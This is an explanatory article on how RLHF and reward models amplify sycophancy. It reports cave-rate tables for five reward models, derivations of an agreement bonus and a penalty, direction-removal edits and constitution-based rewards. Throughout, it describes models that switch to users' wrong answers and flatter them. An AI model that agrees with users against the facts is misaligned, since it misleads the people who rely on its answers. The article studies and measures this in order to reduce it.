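Real raters won't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the researchers prove that agreement still earns a bonus if $B(x)$ is larger than an error term that grows with the average error in the fitted probabilities. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the error term is 0.22. A bias of 0.41 then guarantees a bonus of at least 0.18.

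Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. The researchers conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness comparisons this way, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture by comparing prompt writers' labels with other people's.

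### What optimization does with the bonus

The ideal result of RLHF gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times $e^{k\,r(x,y)}$, as in the derivation of the Generalizable Reward Model. A larger $k$ means stronger optimization. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{k\,r}$ is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections.

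Suppose every agreeing answer gets the bonus of 0.41 and the language model initially agrees with the user's mistake 30% of the time. The rate rises to 39% with $k = 1$ and to 76% with $k = 5$. If the model initially agrees only 1% of the time, the rate rises to 1.5% and 7%, respectively. The outcome therefore depends on the language model's initial sycophancy as well as the reward model's. SFT makes some kinds of sycophancy more common in language models, so it could worsen the result of RLHF without changing the reward model.

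The average bonus can mispredict the effect of strong optimization. Suppose agreeing answers all get 1 point and corrections get 0, except for one correction in a hundred that gets 5. Agreement still rises at $k = 1$, but at $k = 2$ training concentrates on the rare 5-point corrections and agreement falls.

The researchers also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops agreement from rising, in the sense that the trained model stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result. On prompts where the user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty from every agreeing answer:

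$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k} \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{k\,r} \mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{k\,r} \mid \text{correction}]}\right\}.$$

With a uniform bonus of 0.41, the penalty is also 0.41. Applying it requires detecting agreement reliably and knowing that the user is wrong. The researchers did not test this correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

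### How many prompts reward agreement

To find out how common such bonuses are, the researchers used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

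The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions, and similar across datasets and types of reward model.

The researchers then tested whether this average predicts behaviour. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N sampling chose sycophantic answers more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. The prediction held even though they had measured the scores on answers from a different language model.

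The 30 to 40% figure includes questions on which a reward model would have preferred the wrong answer anyway, so it partly measures lack of knowledge rather than sycophancy. The experiments confirm that a reward that favours agreement makes the selected answers more sycophantic. But they start from reward models that are already trained, so they don't test whether biased labels made the reward favour agreement. That claim rests on the theory and on earlier findings about raters.

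### Cave rates in five reward models

To measure cave rates, Fein and colleagues turn each question into a choice between several short replies and treat the reply that the reward model scores highest as its answer. They then add "I think the answer is" and one of the options to the user's message, and score the replies again. Cave rates leave out questions that the model gets wrong before they add the suggestion.

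The datasets cover grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge from 57 subjects (MMLU), factual questions with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA) and various reasoning tasks (BigBench). The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model switched to the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 | 55.3 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
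| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 59.6 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 54.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 25.2 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.0 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 30.5 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 75.6 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |

A reward model can score well on benchmarks and still be sycophantic. Skywork Llama led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time of these tests, but it was sycophantic on half of the mathematics questions it could otherwise answer.

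Some of this switching may be instability rather than deference. When the user suggested the correct answer and the reward model had already ranked it first, AllenAI's model kept it first 99.6% of the time, compared with 89.3% for Skywork Llama and 60.2% for DeBERTa. In the remaining cases, adding the user's suggestion moved the suggested answer out of first place, so sycophancy can't explain the change.

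AllenAI's high cave rates look like deference. On questions it had answered wrongly, it accepted a correct suggestion 70 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 27 to 50% for Skywork Llama. It follows both correct and incorrect suggestions more readily, so its accuracy depends more on whether the user is right.

### Comparing starting models and training recipes

Three pairs of reward models offer a rough test of what matters most. The table gives the difference in cave rate, in percentage points.

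| Comparison | Main difference | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B minus Skywork Qwen 8B | Starting model | +25.8 | +2.0 | −7.8 | −6.0 | +3.5 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B minus Skywork Llama 8B | Training recipe | +24.6 | +26.1 | +14.8 | +24.9 | +22.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B minus Skywork Qwen 8B | Size | +34.4 | +12.7 | +14.1 | +18.0 | +19.8 |

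Switching the starting model from Qwen to Llama changed the cave rate substantially on mathematics but only slightly on general knowledge, and lowered it on the other two datasets. The starting model therefore seems to affect which datasets a reward model caves on more than how often it caves overall.

A difference in mathematical ability may explain the gap on GSM8K. In a separate test with full written solutions, Skywork Qwen 8B preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one 84.9% of the time, and Skywork Llama 75.2%. A model that is weaker at mathematics would score correct and incorrect answers closer together, so a suggestion could reverse their order more easily. Filtering the questions separately for each model may also have contributed to the gap.

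That explanation doesn't work for AllenAI's model. It scored 81.2% on the same solutions, better than Skywork Llama, but favored sycophantic answers much more often on mathematics and everything else. This suggests that the cause is in its preference data or training.

The comparison doesn't isolate the labels, though. Fein and colleagues describe the Skywork models as sharing a training pipeline and differing in base model, and give no further details of their data or starting checkpoints. AllenAI's model, from Malik and colleagues, has a different pipeline, so the amount and sources of data, the labelling and the training settings may all differ. The starting checkpoints may differ too, since the full name of AllenAI's model specifies the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B and Skywork's name doesn't indicate a version. Swapping Qwen for Llama changes the pretraining data and architecture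 as well as the instruction data. Each comparison also uses only one trained model of each kind.

### Why removing one direction fixes length but not sycophancy

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove several biases from finished reward models. For length, they took the average difference in the reward model's final internal state between long and short versions of correct solutions, scaled to length 1, as a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from every internal state $h$ before the output layer computed the score:

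$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The removal worked well on AllenAI's model, which had penalized long answers. Before it, the model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was short but only 56.2% when it was long. Afterward, the figures were 81.9% and 75.5%.

The sycophancy direction was built from replies that agreed with the user's suggestion and replies that didn't. The table shows the effect of removing this direction from AllenAI's model.

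| Dataset | Caves to a wrong suggestion, before | After | Accepts a right suggestion after an initial error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 88.7 | 96.3 | 27.6 |
| MMLU | 50.0 | 36.2 | 82.6 | 37.2 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5 | 23.2 | 70.1 | 27.5 |
| BigBench | 55.4 | 52.4 | 78.0 | 19.6 |

The model became much worse at using good suggestions, and on mathematics it also accepted bad ones more often. Skywork Qwen 8B improved more. On BigBench, the rate at which it accepted bad suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but the rate at which it accepted right ones also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

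A linear correction suits length because a developer never wants length to affect the reward. Agreement with the user should still count when the reward model can't identify the correct answer, but removing one direction can't make the weight of the user's suggestion depend on whether the model can identify that answer. The agreement penalty in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* avoids this problem only by assuming that the developer can tell when the user is wrong.

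A second test fits this explanation. In AllenAI's model, a linear classifier separated long from short answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996, and removing one direction reduced this to 0.509, about chance. The classifier was worse at separating agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models before any removal. Both kinds of agreement look similar inside the model, so an edit that removes one tends to remove the other. The classifier wasn't tested on separating agreement from disagreement, so these results don't show that agreement in general is hard to detect.

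### The penalty for admitting doubt

Hedging, like sycophancy, can lead a reward model to favour a wrong answer over a correct one. The accuracy loss from hedging mentioned earlier ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork Qwen 0.6B. On mathematics, Skywork Llama preferred a hedged correct answer to a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

The penalty for hedging also has little to do with the reward model's own uncertainty. Skywork Llama scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version on nearly every mathematics question, including those where it couldn't identify the correct answer.

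Removing one direction worked well against this bias, unlike sycophancy. The average penalty fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The remaining preference also reflected the model's knowledge. On PlausibleQA, Skywork Llama now favoured the plain version on 74.3% of the questions it got right and 23.1% of those it got wrong.

Among the five models, those that caved more often did not consistently penalize hedging more. AllenAI's model caved far more often than Skywork Llama but penalized hedging slightly less (22.6 points versus 27.1). DeBERTa caved most and had the smallest hedging penalty, although its accuracy on mathematics was already close to chance and had little room to fall.

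Fein and colleagues measured something closer to calibration by adding "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers. They checked whether a reward model gave its best score to a version with higher stated confidence on questions it could answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork Llama, 0.27 for AllenAI's model, 0.18 for Skywork Qwen 8B and almost zero for DeBERTa. Skywork Qwen 8B had the lowest overall cave rate, so resisting suggestions doesn't seem to guarantee a high correlation. The test covers only the confidence stated in the answer, not the reward model's own confidence.

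### A sycophantic reward without human raters

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model whose preference for sycophancy is directly visible. They began with the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude, a long document that describes how the model should behave. From it they derived 329 separately scored behaviours, of which they used 89. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's scores:

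$$r(x,y) = \sum_i \beta_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score for behaviour $i$ and $\beta_i$ is its weight.

To score sycophancy, a grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the same model, and compares the two answers to see how far the original judgment shifted toward what the user wanted to hear. Praise therefore counts as sycophantic only if the model wouldn't have given it without seeing that opinion.

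Three language models, rather than humans, ranked the candidate answers. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each had the whole constitution in the prompt, and the team fitted a separate set of weights to each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. With Gemma's weights, if two answers have the same scores on the other 88 behaviours, the more sycophantic one gets the higher reward.

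The paper doesn't give the size of these weights or their uncertainty. The team estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings, and an effect can be split unpredictably among the weights of related behaviours, so a small positive weight could be due to chance. Each language model also scored the behaviours itself, so the difference in sign might partly reflect how the models scored them.

Because the weight is explicit, a developer can change it. Gaebler and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty for shifting toward the user's view, and an equal penalty for shifting away from it to seem independent. They used the new reward to choose the best candidate answers and trained the language models on them with SFT. They then had each model rate the same piece of writing out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. The gap between the two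 ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training data included only poems and mathematical solutions. Some gap remained even with the strongest penalty, partly because the grader makes mistakes.

The team also refitted the weights under the constraint that no undesirable behaviour could have a positive weight. Adding the sycophancy penalty to this version gave similar results. The constraint alone stops the reward from directly favouring sycophancy, but it could leave the weight on sycophancy at zero, and sycophantic answers might still benefit from other behaviours that raise the score.

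Every training run included the same 250 general demonstrations from the Tulu 3 collection, so the experiment can't show whether instruction data increases or reduces sycophancy.

### Labels or the starting model?

The best causal evidence that reward models absorb bias from labels concerns gender stereotyping rather than sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues had models recommend one of two jobs, then flipped an increasing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotyped choice. They trained five existing neural reward models on the altered labels and used each to select training answers for language models. With only the labels changed, the language models made substantially more stereotyped recommendations as the share of flipped labels rose. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which the training had never covered. Reward models built from the 89 scored behaviours passed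 on much less of the bias, because none of those behaviours captures which gender an answer favours.

Sycophantic labels would plausibly work the same way. Blank and colleagues' experiment supports this for language models, since swapping the labels on a set of preference pairs nearly eliminated caving.

DeBERTa's results also suggest that instruction data isn't necessary for sycophancy. DeBERTa is a text encoder pretrained on ordinary text, without instruction tuning, yet the reward model built on it had the highest cave rate on every dataset. This reward model is a poor comparison with the newer ones because its accuracy was weak and its rankings were unstable, so its higher cave rate doesn't show that instruction tuning reduces sycophancy.

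There is less evidence that the starting model is a source of sycophancy. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some values from their starting models, and switching from Qwen to Llama made a large difference on mathematics. But if instruction tuning had made one of those starting models generally deferential, its reward model should have favored deferential answers more than the other one on all four datasets, and neither did.

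Labels and starting models also partly overlap as sources of sycophancy, because language models now write many of the labels. GPT-4o labelled most of the pairs behind Malik and colleagues' best reward models, and Gemma's rankings produced the positive weight on sycophancy. If instruction tuning makes a language model more deferential when it judges answers, that deference could reach a reward model through its preference data, even one that started from a base model and never trained on a demonstration.
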